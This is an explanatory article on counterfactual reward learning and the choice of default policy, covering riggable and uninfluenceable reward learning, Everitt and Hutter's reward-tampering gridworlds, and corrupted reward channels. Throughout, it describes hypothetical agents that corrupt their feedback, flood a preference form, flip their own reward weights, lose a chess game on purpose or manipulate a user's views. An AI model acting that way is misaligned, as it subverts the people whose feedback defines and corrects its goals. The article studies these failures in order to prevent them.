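# Choosing the default policy in counterfactual reward learning

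## How counterfactual reward learning works

Counterfactual reward learning is a proposed way of building artificial agents that learn their goals from people. The agent pursues the goal it would have learned if it had followed, from the beginning, a fixed rule of behaviour that its designers chose in advance, called the default policy. Systems that learn a goal while pursuing it can often score better by influencing the people who teach them than by doing what those people want. Counterfactual reward learning is meant to prevent this by making the goal depend only on the feedback that people would have given under the default policy, so that tampering with their actual feedback does not change the goal. Stuart Armstrong, Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and several co-authors developed the idea in papers from 2017 onwards. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based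 Reinforcement Learners*, also pointed out that such an agent can learn only what the default policy would have revealed, so the choice of policy matters a great deal.

### Learning a goal while pursuing it

The setting is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, and its history is the list of its actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that uses the history to give the next action, or a probability for each possible action. A reward function assigns a number to a course of events, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward.

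Programmers ordinarily write the reward function by hand, which is hard to do well. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe the usual cycle. The designer writes a simple function that seems to fit the user's aims, the agent finds an unintended behaviour that scores highly, and the designer adds another requirement. In reward learning, the system instead infers the reward function from feedback data, such as people's answers, ratings, demonstrations or corrections. The reward predictor is the component that uses this data to evaluate a possible course of events.

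If learning finished before the agent began to act, the agent could not influence the result. When the two overlap, the agent's actions can affect people's feedback, which its score depends on. Everitt and Hutter imagine a city that puts a system named AIgov in charge of its water, traffic and public funding. AIgov learns the residents' preferences from a web form. While testing improvements to the form, it finds that it can submit as many preferences as it likes. Soon it is approving all its own actions, including these submissions, and they outnumber the residents' preferences in the data. This is called data corruption, which means that the agent's actions have caused the feedback to stop reflecting what people want.

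This can happen even if AIgov's planning has no bugs. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traced the motive to a conflict between learning one's future values and following one's current ones. An agent that plans well and can foresee how its actions will change its goal will take that change into account, as it does every other effect of its actions.

### A child asks a parent about a career

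A small example from Armstrong and colleagues shows when the motive arises. A child is hesitating between two reward functions, one for becoming a banker and one for becoming a doctor. The banker function is easier to satisfy, so it gives a reward of 10 whatever happens, while the doctor function gives 1. The child's only action is to ask either the mother or the father, and the child then adopts whichever career that parent names. The four possible worlds are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's.

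Suppose the child knows that the world is BD. Asking the mother leads to a payoff of 10 and asking the father to a payoff of 1, so the child asks the mother. It has learned nothing by doing so, since it knew both answers already; it has simply picked its own reward function. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. To define the term they take the expected reward function at the end of learning, that is, the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. In symbols this is

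$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\; e_\rho(h_n),$$

where $h_m$ is the history so far, $h_n$ a complete history that continues it, $\pi$ the agent's policy, $\xi$ its prior belief about the world, and $e_\rho(h_n)$ the average reward function that the learning process $\rho$ yields after $h_n$. The process is unriggable if this sum comes out the same for every policy, from every starting history. Otherwise it is riggable.

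Rigging can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose both reward functions deduct 1 for asking the mother. Asking her is now worse than asking the father under either function, since a banker gets 9 instead of 10 and a doctor gets 0 instead of 1. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy certain to lose reward under every reward function the process might learn.

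Now suppose the child regards all four worlds as equally likely. Each parent says "banker" with probability one half, so the expected reward function is an even mixture of the two careers whichever parent the child asks, which makes the process unriggable. But the child's choice still decides the outcome in the worlds where the parents disagree, and no prior fact about the world fixes the child's proper career. If the mother says "banker", the child becomes a banker for certain, while BB and BD remain equally likely, so "banker" would have to be the right career in BD. If the father says "doctor", the child becomes a doctor for certain, while BD and DD remain equally likely, so "doctor" would have to be the right career in BD, which is a contradiction.

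An agent may exploit a reward learning process even when it cannot change the expected reward function. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss to decide its side. On heads it plays white and its reward function rewards a white win, and on tails it plays black and the function rewards a black win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them and then play to lose, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

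What rules this out is a stronger property. Suppose the child is sure that its parents agree, so that the world is either BB or DD. Then the world has already settled which career is right, and asking either parent merely reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues call a process of this kind uninfluenceable. Formally, there must be some fixed assignment $\eta$ of reward functions to environments such that

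$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\; P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi),$$

with $R$ a reward function and $\mu$ an environment, here one of the four worlds. The agent's history enters only through the last factor, as evidence about which environment the agent is in. Its actions can sharpen that evidence, but they have no effect on the assignment.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds in a weaker form, in which every unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one, provided that we can enlarge the set of environments and assign odd reward functions to them. For the child with four equally likely worlds, the construction assigns to BB a reward function that matches neither parent's recommendation: one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function.

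### Three ways to treat feedback that has not arrived

Everitt and Hutter approach the problem through system design. Their agent plans by simulating possible futures and using the reward predictor to evaluate each one. These futures include simulated feedback, so the designer has to decide whether the predictor should train on it. They define three reward functions that differ only in this choice.

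Write $a$ for actions, $o$ for observations and $d$ for feedback data, so that $ao_{1:k}$ is the run of actions and observations from step 1 to step $k$. The present step is $t$, and $d_{<t}$ is the feedback received before it. $RP_t(ao_{1:k} \mid d)$ is the value that the reward predictor gives to that run of events after training on the data $d$. The stationary reward function uses past feedback only:

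$$\tilde R^{\text{stat}}_t(aod_{1:k}) = RP_t(ao_{1:k} \mid d_{<t}).$$

If AIgov worked this way, it would gain nothing by flooding the web form with fake submissions, because it would evaluate that plan using the feedback residents had sent in up to today. But the reward function changes with each new piece of feedback, so the agent may drop tomorrow the plans it makes today. Everitt and Hutter compare this to someone who keeps making dental appointments and always cancels at the last minute. An agent that foresees these changes has a reason to prevent them, for instance by incapacitating the people who supply the data. A stationary agent also fails to use what it knows. Even if it has worked out that people object to stealing, it will still steal if the reward predictor has not yet received feedback to that effect.

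The dynamic reward function adds the simulated feedback to the past feedback:

$$\tilde R^{\text{dyn}}_t(aod_{1:k}) = RP_t(ao_{1:k} \mid d_{<t}\, d_{t:k}).$$

This agent expects people to object to the theft and so may never begin it. It is also consistent over time, since it plans with its future learning in view. Unfortunately it can plan to feed the predictor whatever data makes the plan look good. Everitt and Hutter show this with a predictor that works like a lookup table and returns the latest reward on record for each history. Let the true reward be below one half for every history. A policy that leaves the data alone then collects less than one half at each step, while a policy that keeps writing a reward of 1 into the table for whatever it has just done collects 1 at each step, more than twice as much. (An agent that reasons by Bayes' rule about a single true reward function escapes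 this, as the later discussion of direct learning explains.)

The counterfactual reward function is a compromise between these two. It uses feedback from the whole course of events, as the dynamic one does, but takes that feedback from a different course of events:

$$\tilde R^{\text{count}}_t(aod_{1:k}) = \sum_{\tilde d_{1:k}} \xi_{aod_{1:k}}\big(\tilde d_{1:k} \mid do(\pi_1 = \pi_{\text{default}})\big)\; RP_t(ao_{1:k} \mid \tilde d_{1:k}).$$

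The symbol $\tilde d_{1:k}$ stands for a sequence of feedback from the first step to step $k$, and the tilde marks it as imagined. The sum runs over all such sequences. Each sequence contributes the value the predictor would give to the plan after training on it, multiplied by the probability that this feedback would have occurred under the default policy.

That probability is the first factor in the sum, and it takes more unpacking. The letter $\xi$ is the agent's belief, a probability distribution over hypotheses about its environment. The subscript $aod_{1:k}$ means that the agent has first updated this belief on the course of events under evaluation, including the real feedback. Written out, with $\nu$ for a single hypothesis and $X$ for any event,

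$$\xi_{aod_{1:k}}(X) = \sum_\nu \xi(\nu \mid aod_{1:k})\, \nu(X).$$

The expression $do(\pi_1 = \pi_{\text{default}})$, which comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, sets the policy at step 1 to the default policy by fiat. The agent then uses everything it has learned about the actual world to work out what people would have told it if it had followed the default policy from the start. AIgov would ask what the residents would have typed into the form if the default policy had been running the city. Its own fake submissions would then matter only as evidence that the form accepts fakes.

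The actions and observations in $RP_t(ao_{1:k} \mid \tilde d_{1:k})$ have no tilde because they belong to the real plan that the predictor is evaluating. Only the standard the predictor uses comes from the imagined world.

Everitt and Hutter list several advantages. The function stays the same from one step to the next, so the agent is consistent over time and has no need to block new data. The method also uses the agent's knowledge. It works with any reward predictor, even an ordinary neural network that doesn't use Bayes' rule, because only the agent has to reason about what would have happened. The disadvantage is the extra computation needed to simulate a second stream of data and train the predictor on it, in principle at every time step.

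### The envelope and the general construction

Armstrong and colleagues explain the same idea with an envelope. Suppose a new agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago. If it obeys properly, it can only find out what is inside. If it is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own reward function and put that in. In the third version, it is told to maximise what someone would have put in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still put in its own message, but that message is not evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained. The default policy in this third version is to stay switched off. Everitt and Hutter note a similarity to an earlier envelope example in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where the designers hide the goal and the agent must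 reason about what it would read if it had access.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, had already worked out a case in which an event X decides between two reward functions. The agent's actions may affect the chance of X, so Armstrong and O'Rourke replace it with Y, the event that X would happen if the agent always followed a default policy. To find the probability of Y, the agent uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable starting state from its history, then calculates the probability of X from that state under the default policy. They prove that Y is unriggable.

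The 2020 construction is more general and applies to any learning process whatever. Take the original process $\rho$, however riggable, and choose a default policy. For each environment $\mu$, define

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\text{default}}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_{\text{default}}, \mu)\; P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

In the environment $\mu$, the default policy leads to each complete history $h_n$ with some probability, and after each history the original process would have settled on some reward function. The sum averages over the histories. The result is a fixed assignment of reward functions to environments, as the definition of "uninfluenceable" requires. Using it as $\eta$ in the earlier formula gives a new learning process that the agent cannot influence. Everitt and Hutter's counterfactual scheme is the same apart from notation, and Armstrong and colleagues say that it is uninfluenceable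 in their sense.

In the child example, the table gives the probability that "banker" is the right career in each world under three default policies.

| World (mother's answer, father's answer) | Default: ask the mother | Default: ask the father | Default: toss a coin to decide whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BD | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| DB | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the riggable case, the child knows that the world is BD. If the default policy is to ask the mother, as in Armstrong and colleagues' gridworld experiments, the child knows that it should be a banker whichever parent it actually asks. Asking the mother still carries a penalty of 1, so the child asks the father, hears "doctor", and becomes a banker anyway, for a payoff of 10. The original child incurred the penalty by asking the mother, even though it could already predict her answer.

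Real feedback is still useful to the child, but now as evidence of what the mother would have said, since her answer is the one that counts. Suppose the mother is equally likely to give either answer and the parents agree four times in five. If the child asks the father and hears "banker", the probability that the mother would have said "banker" rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If it hears "doctor", that probability falls to 0.2.

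### The algorithm, step by step

Everitt and Hutter's *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaced their earlier report, and its 2021 revision gives the scheme as an algorithm. The revision distinguishes the intended reward function, which captures what the user wants, from the implemented one, which the system is running at a given moment and which may be wrong. In its notation, the default policy is $\pi^{\text{safe}}$.

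Its running example is a small grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there, but the implemented reward function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks. The user stands on one square and corrects the function if the agent comes by. Two other squares hold the weights that the function gives to rocks and to diamonds, and each weight flips between −1 and +1 whenever the agent stands on its square. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both weights to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

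The counterfactual agent starts with a candidate policy and uses its model of the world to simulate the rest of the episode under that policy. The simulation includes the positions of the rocks and diamonds, the agent's actions and the changes to the implemented reward function.

The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer the intended reward function from the whole sequence of past and simulated events. A correct model of the grid will treat the user's actions during the agent's visit as evidence of the user's wishes, but not a weight that flipped because the agent stood on it.

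After sampling a probable intention for the user, the agent simulates, starting from the first state, the implemented reward functions that would have arisen under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. Everitt and Hutter suppose that this policy walks to the user and stays there. In the simulation, the user therefore corrects the reward function so that it rewards diamonds and penalises rocks.

The last step is to score the candidate policy by

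$$V^\pi = \sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(S_i; \tilde\Theta^R_i),$$

where $S_i$ is the state at step $i$ in the first simulation, $\tilde\Theta^R_i$ is the implemented reward function at the same step in the second, and $m$ is the last step of the episode. The plan to collect everything now loses a point for each rock in the goal area, for as long as the corrected function is in force. Flipping the weights has done nothing for it. The agent repeats the sampling to even out chance, does the same for every other policy it is considering, and acts on the one with the best score. Here that is to gather diamonds.

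Counterfactual reward learning evaluates the state at step $i$ with the reward function that would have been in force at step $i$ under the default policy. A default policy that took a long time to reach the user would therefore leave the mistaken preference for rocks in place for just as long.

### What the theorem proves and what it assumes

Everitt and Hutter distinguish two kinds of incentive an agent might have to choose a policy that corrupts data, in order to specify what the scheme achieves. The incentive is direct if the agent prefers the policy because the corrupted data misleads the reward predictor into giving high rewards, and indirect if the agent prefers it for any other reason.

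The formal test for a direct incentive to corrupt the feedback data compares two policies that differ only in that data. Both produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, in every environment the agent considers possible and for every true reward function. Ordinary policies could hardly differ in this way, since corrupting the data usually takes some action, so Everitt and Hutter let the policy choose a distortion of the data separately from its action. If the agent values the two policies differently, the difference must come from the data, and the agent has a direct incentive to corrupt it. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent with the counterfactual reward function always values the two policies equally.

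The proof uses an identity that resembles the law of total expectation, $\sum_x \xi(x)\,\xi_x(y) = \xi(y)$. An agent's forecast after seeing some evidence $x$ equals, on average, its current forecast. The child's two possible forecasts after asking the father, 0.8 and 0.2, are equally likely and average to the original 0.5. Similarly, when the agent computes the value of a policy, it averages over all the real feedback that might arrive, and that feedback drops out of the sum. Three things remain, and each is the same for both policies. The agent's belief about its environment does not depend on which policy it is considering, each sequence of actions and observations has equal probability by assumption, and the imagined feedback comes from the default policy in either case. So the two values are equal.

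This result is narrower than "the agent will not corrupt its data", and Everitt and Hutter say explicitly that indirect incentives can remain. They give the example of an action that, as a side effect, adds a data entry assigning maximal reward to repeating the action. If an agent with the stationary reward function takes this action once by accident, it may keep taking it forever. A counterfactual agent trains its predictor on the entries that the default policy would have produced instead of those its own behaviour produces. This seems to break the loop, unless the default policy would also have taken the action, in which case the false entry appears in the imagined data too.

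The revised version of the 2019 paper reaches a related conclusion using a diagram of the causal links between actions, states and reward functions. The only reason such an agent may have to influence its implemented reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. Everitt and Hutter need three assumptions for this. First, the implemented reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. Second, the function must carry no information about how the world works, or the agent might change it just to learn from the user's reaction. Third, the reward for a state must depend on that state and not on the reward function the system is running at the time. They warn that many settings will not fully meet these conditions.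 The conclusion also doesn't rule out the agent seeking information in ways its users would dislike.

All the versions also assume that the agent can work out what the feedback would have been. Everitt and Hutter put this in causal terms, saying that the agent must be able to learn about the mechanism that produces the reward function, and that this mechanism must work the same way in the actual world and the imagined one.

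The only condition these results place on the default policy is that it is fixed. The theorem holds whether the default policy asks sensible questions, does nothing, or bribes the user. In the world BD, a child whose default is to ask the mother should be a banker and a child whose default is to ask the father should be a doctor, and both learning processes are uninfluenceable.

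## Why the default policy limits what the agent can learn

A counterfactual agent can explore, ask questions and learn how its world works, but its reward predictor trains only on the feedback that people would have given under the default policy. Everitt and Hutter pointed out that the agent therefore cannot ask for the particular information it needs. If it does not know how to evaluate a plan, it can learn how only if the default policy "wanders into a situation where the relevant data is generated".

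### Feedback that would never have arrived

Suppose AIgov's default policy runs the city exactly as the previous administration did, while residents use the web form to comment on what they see. AIgov is now considering a tram line. Nobody would have proposed one under the default policy, so nobody would have commented on one, and the imagined feedback that trains the predictor contains nothing about trams. Even if AIgov asks about trams on the form and collects ten thousand answers, those answers help only if they improve its forecast of what residents would have typed about other things, such as the buses.

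The predictor still has to give the tram plan some value. The lookup-table predictor in Everitt and Hutter's examples gives any plan without an entry the average of all recorded rewards. If the default policy would have produced three entries, with rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the tram plan gets 0.4, and so does a plan that floods the old town. A neural network might give the two plans different values, but it would still be extrapolating from the same three entries.

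The agent can miss corrections in the same way. In the 2021 revision of their later paper, Everitt and Hutter warn that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update to its reward function if the user would not have made that update under the default policy. Suppose that, in their grid of rocks and diamonds, the user sees the agent push a diamond somewhere inconvenient and changes the reward function in response. The agent may disregard the change because the push would never have happened under a default policy that stays at the user's side.

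To remedy this, Everitt and Hutter suggest combining feedback about situations other than the agent's own with a default policy that either seeks knowledge or acts at random. A knowledge-seeking policy chooses actions for the information they should yield. A random policy might be combined with importance sampling (a way of weighting samples) to focus the simulated feedback. These remedies are meant to improve coverage, the extent to which a policy's feedback bears on the situations the agent will have to evaluate.

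### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested counterfactual learning on the child's choice of career, modelled as a grid four squares wide and three high. The father is at the west end of the middle row and the mother at the east end. The agent starts in the square next to the father, with money directly to the north and a stethoscope directly to the south. The banker function gives 10 for entering the money square, the doctor function gives 1 for entering the stethoscope square, and both subtract 0.1 every turn. An episode ends when the agent enters either of those squares or walks into a wall, or after ten steps.

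The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer it receives determines its reward function. If it goes straight for the money or the stethoscope without asking a parent, its reward function is an equal mixture of the reward functions for the two careers.

The experiments compared a standard agent, which uses this learning process unchanged, with a counterfactual agent, which uses the version built on the default policy "east, east, east". That policy leads to the mother and then into the wall, so for this agent the right career is whichever one the mother would name. Both agents learned by Q-learning, a common method in which the agent estimates the reward that each action will eventually bring in each state and corrects the estimate after every try. There were 36 states, because the agent could be in any of twelve squares and could be certain of "banker", certain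 of "doctor" or evenly split. The exploration rate was 0.1, so about one action in ten was random. Armstrong and colleagues ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up and averaged the results.

They repeated the comparison for four possible starting beliefs of the agent. The table gives the value of the policy each agent settled on.

| What the agent believes at the start | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, judged by the mother's answer |
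|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both parents will say "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both agents know that the mother will say "banker", the counterfactual agent goes one step north and takes the money. The standard agent's reward function does not become the banker function until the agent hears her say it, so the agent walks to her and back, which takes five turns instead of one.

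When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. If it asks neither, it keeps an even mixture of the reward functions, under which the money is worth 5. It goes north for the money and counts a reward of 4.9, although under the doctor function it has earned nothing and used a turn. The counterfactual agent goes south for the stethoscope.

When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, each agent has to ask somebody. The standard agent asks the father, who is nearer, and collects whatever he recommends. It takes three turns and gets a reward of 9.7 or 0.7, an average of 5.2. The counterfactual agent needs the mother's answer, so it takes five turns and gets 9.5 or 0.5, an average of 5.0. If the mother's answer determines the reward, the standard agent does well only when the parents agree. When they disagree, it fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3. Its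 average over all four cases is 2.45.

In the last row the parents always agree, so the original process was uninfluenceable to begin with. Both agents ask the father.

Some of these results depend on which parent's answer counts as correct. Armstrong and colleagues treat the counterfactual process as correct and score both agents against it, so the default policy "go to the mother" both supplies the evidence and defines the right answer. The first two rows show faults whichever parent one trusts. Walking to the mother and back loses 0.4 of reward under either reward function, and an agent that takes the money when both parents would say "doctor" is making a mistake. But the 2.45 in the third row is a low score only if the mother's answer is taken as correct.

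### Other default policies in the same grid

Armstrong and colleagues ran the experiment with a single default policy. Their rules are simple enough that the results for other policies can be calculated by hand. The figures that follow come from such a calculation, not from their paper.

Suppose the default policy goes west to the father. In the first row of the table, the right career is now doctor. The counterfactual agent now goes south and scores 0.9, whereas before it went north and scored 9.9. The standard agent still visits the mother and takes the money, but its score drops from 9.5 to −0.5. In the third row, the standard agent behaves exactly as before, asking the father, but its true score rises from 2.45 to 5.2, the same as the counterfactual agent's.

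If the default policy instead goes straight north without asking either parent, the original learning process ends with an even mixture of the two reward functions in all four worlds. The counterfactual agent therefore has the even mixture as its reward function whatever its parents think. Under this mixture, going north is worth 4.9 and going south 0.4. Its parents' answers would not change its reward function, and each step taken to visit them would reduce its reward by 0.1, so the agent goes straight north to the money.

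In worlds where both parents would say "doctor", this agent does exactly what the standard agent did and scores −0.1 by the parents' standard. Its learning process is uninfluenceable, so it has not rigged anything or avoided an unwelcome answer. But the process assigns the same reward function to every world, so the agent has nothing to learn.

The average scores understate this harm. When all four pairs of answers are equally likely and the mother is the judge, the agent that asks nobody averages 4.9, only 0.1 less than the agent that asks her. The gap is small because the money is worth ten times as much as the stethoscope, so an agent that always takes the money loses little by being wrong half the time. If the stethoscope were also worth 10, asking the mother would score 9.5 every time, while asking nobody would still average 4.9.

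### Fixing the target and supplying the evidence

A default policy sets the target, which is the reward function that counts as right in each possible world. It also supplies the evidence, which is the imagined feedback from which the reward predictor learns to evaluate plans. The two roles are easy to confuse because the same imagined behaviour does both, but a policy can perform one role well and the other badly. "Go to the father" and "go to the mother" both yield a definite answer in every world and differ only in their target. "Go north" sets a target just as firmly, but it supplies no evidence about what anybody wants.

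A counterfactual agent's score against its own target therefore doesn't measure whether the default policy was a good choice. The agent that heads north would get a perfect score if it were judged against the even mixture. Judging a default policy requires a standard that doesn't depend on that policy. In Everitt and Hutter's grid of rocks and diamonds, that standard is the user's wish for diamonds. A default policy that avoided both the user and the squares that alter the weights would leave the mistaken reward for rocks in place. The counterfactual agent would then gather rocks and have no incentive to tamper with anything.

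The original 2019 version of that paper has an example in which the designers deliberately use the default policy to fix the agent's target. The grid contains an expert, whose feedback is correct, and a fool, who praises rocks and diamonds alike. The agent has explored the whole map and knows what feedback each would give. The default policy crosses only the left half of the map, where it can reach the expert but not the fool, so only the expert's feedback goes into the reward predictor. If the designers had chosen a route that led only to the fool, the same agent with the same knowledge would have set out to collect rocks as well as diamonds.

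Designers want a default policy under which people give trustworthy feedback, because that feedback defines the agent's target. They also want the policy to draw out feedback on as many situations as possible, so that the agent has more evidence about the target. These aims can conflict, since a policy that gets into more situations has more chances to disturb the people whose feedback it collects.

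### Feedback about other situations

The conflict would be severe if an agent could learn about a situation only by being in it, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward in each state concerns that state, so the default policy would have to enter every situation the agent might later need to evaluate, including harmful ones.

Decoupled data is feedback about situations other than the one the agent is in when it receives the feedback. For example, residents can tell AIgov what they would think of a tram line before it is built. The parents' answers in the gridworld are also decoupled. Under the default policy "east, east, east", the mother's one-word answer at the far end of the row determines the value of both the money and the stethoscope, though the agent reaches neither. Under "go north", the agent enters the money square but learns nothing about whether money is the right goal.

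Kinds of feedback differ in what they can cover. Stories can describe anything. Everitt and Hutter observe that a person's actions mostly give information about what those actions lead to, so they let the predictor look ahead. Comparisons between past events cover only the past, although a cautious predictor can avoid assigning a high value to a situation that looks good until feedback from a trusted situation confirms it.

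*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows how much decoupled feedback is enough in a world with finitely many states, each of which has a true reward that the agent may observe wrongly. The paper illustrates the problem with ordinary feedback using a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. The sensor shows the maximum reward there, and no reading from any other place contradicts it.

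With decoupled feedback, an agent in state $s$ sees a randomly chosen state $s'$ together with a report of its reward. The report may be blank, if $s'$ is not observable from $s$. A state is corrupt if some report that the agent receives there is false. The theorem needs a limit on corruption, which has two parts:

- No state in a certain set $\mathcal{S}^{\text{safe}}$ is corrupt.
- At most $q$ of the remaining states are corrupt.

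The class of environments that the agent considers possible must also be countable and "communicating". This means that the agent can get from any state to any other in an expected time of at most some finite $D$, the same for the whole class. Write $\mathcal{S}^{\text{obs}}_{s'}$ for the set of states from which the reward of $s'$ is observable. If every state $s'$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{S}^{\text{obs}}_{s'} \cap \mathcal{S}^{\text{safe}} \neq \emptyset \quad \text{or} \quad |\mathcal{S}^{\text{obs}}_{s'}| > 2q,$$

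then there exists a policy that learns the true reward function in a finite expected number of steps.

In the proof, the agent can believe any report on $s'$ that comes from a safe state. If more than $2q$ states report on $s'$, at most $q$ of them are wrong, so the majority is right. It is therefore enough for the agent to collect, from every state, a report on each state observable from there. Everitt and colleagues show that a random walk eventually does this. From any starting point, the walk has a chance of at least $1/(2|\mathcal{A}|^{2D})$ of reaching a given state within $2D$ steps, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and each visit yields a report on a given $s'$ with probability $1/|\mathcal{S}|$. Summing over all pairs of states gives an expected total of at most $4D\,|\mathcal{A}|^{2D}\,|\mathcal{S}|^3$ steps.

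This bound is finite but enormous, at about $8 \times 10^{16}$ for twelve states, four actions and $D = 10$. An actual random walk on a small grid would finish far sooner. A policy based on the first condition could need far fewer steps than the bound. Suppose the agent can observe the rewards of all twelve squares from one safe square. By the usual formula for collecting a complete set of randomly drawn items, a default policy that waited there would observe every square's reward within about 37 steps on average, without entering the other eleven.

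A small example from the same paper shows what decoupling adds. There are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. In both states the agent receives the same reports, namely 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. If either report were false, both states would have to be corrupt, so the reports are true. An ordinary reinforcement learner would see only the 0 while in the first state and only the 1 while in the second. It could rule out just one of the four possible reward functions, the one that has both rewards the wrong way round. (Each reward here has two observers, which is not more than $2q = 2$. The condition in the theorem is thus sufficient but not necessary, since two observers who agree cannot both be wrong if only one state is corrupt.)

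Everitt and colleagues then check which kinds of feedback are likely to meet the condition. An ordinary reward signal meets it only if there is no corruption, because each state is observed only from itself. Watching a person act is better, but it mainly gives information about states a few steps away, so a state may still have too few observers. Stories can describe any state and are available in many places, so a state could realistically have more than $2q$ observers. Careful evaluations by a supervisor can meet the other condition if the agent receives them back in the laboratory, where the designers have made sure that nothing distorts them.

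Decoupled feedback eases the evidence problem considerably for a counterfactual agent, provided that the default policy goes where such feedback is available and that people think to comment on the situations that will matter. If nobody would ever have described a state, the agent gets no feedback about it anywhere, and the theorem does not cover that case. The theorem also assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on what the report is about. This assumption fits a faulty sensor but not a public that misjudges tram lines, because people would make the same mistake on every form and a majority vote would repeat it. Everitt and colleagues say that irrational or mistaken people call for different assumptions, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how rich decoupled data has to be and how to measure its richness.

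Decoupled data also cannot determine the target. Suppose the mother says "banker", the father says "doctor", and at most one of them is wrong, so $q = 1$. The value of the money then has two observers, who contradict each other, but the theorem requires more than $2q$ observers unless a square is known to be safe. It therefore applies only if the designers declare one parent's square safe, and they make the same declaration when they pick a default policy that visits that parent.

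## The case for an inactive or cautious default policy

The default policy's effects on people become part of the agent's target. If it flatters the residents of a city, the agent will serve the wishes of flattered residents. It therefore seems that the default policy should disturb people as little as possible, so that their feedback reflects what they want when nobody has influenced them. Everitt and Hutter give this reason for their safe policy. Designers choose it to have minimal influence on the reward function, so the resulting function may be "a good indication of what a non-manipulated user wants".

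Such a policy also makes reward prediction easier. A predictor trained on the feedback the agent actually receives must identify which entries the agent has corrupted. In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter argue that even a naive predictor, which takes feedback at face value, is enough if a safe policy would have produced that feedback.

Work on changing preferences has led to a similar standard. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, which always takes an action that does nothing. They call the way a person's evaluations would develop under this policy the natural reward evolution. One of the eight objectives they compare scores each step by the evaluations the person would have had at that step if the system had done nothing:

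$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, $R_\theta$ is the corresponding reward function, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy and $H$ is the number of steps. Everitt and Hutter's score for a candidate policy has much the same form, but their agent also uses real events to improve its forecast of the imagined ones.

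Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at 100. A system that maximizes the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob would have kept his original views under the inaction policy, so an objective based on that policy uses his original ratings throughout, and the system leaves him alone. This objective also allows Bob's views to change. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, he returns to his earlier views when the system does nothing, and the objective then uses those views. A system that always used his first ratings would keep showing him conspiracy theories.

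### A policy that does nothing

In 2017, Armstrong proposed counterfactual reward learning and suggested two default policies, a pure learning policy and doing nothing, which he treated as equivalent to switching the agent off. Suppose an agent will either tidy or cook, and a human will decide which, with equal probability. The agent may prefer to toss a coin now so that it knows its task without waiting. The toss leaves the expected reward function unchanged, so the process is unriggable, but it takes the decision away from the human. If the default policy is to wait, the agent's proper task is the one the human would have chosen after the wait, and a coin toss gives no information about that choice.

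Doing nothing works well here because the human was going to decide anyway. The policy counterfactual of *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* shows what the default policy must do when the relevant fact would not have come out by itself. Here $X$ is again the event that decides between two reward functions, and $Y$ the event that $X$ would have happened under the default policy. Let $\mu$ be the agent's model of the world, $s_0$ the starting state, $h$ the history so far, and $I_X(h_n)$ the probability that $X$ happened in the complete history $h_n$. Then

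$$I_Y(h) = \sum_s \mu(s_0 = s \mid h) \sum_{h_n} \mu(h_n \mid s_0 = s, \pi_{\text{default}})\, I_X(h_n),$$

and the agent maximises

$$R(Y) = I_Y R_0 + (1 - I_Y) R_1.$$

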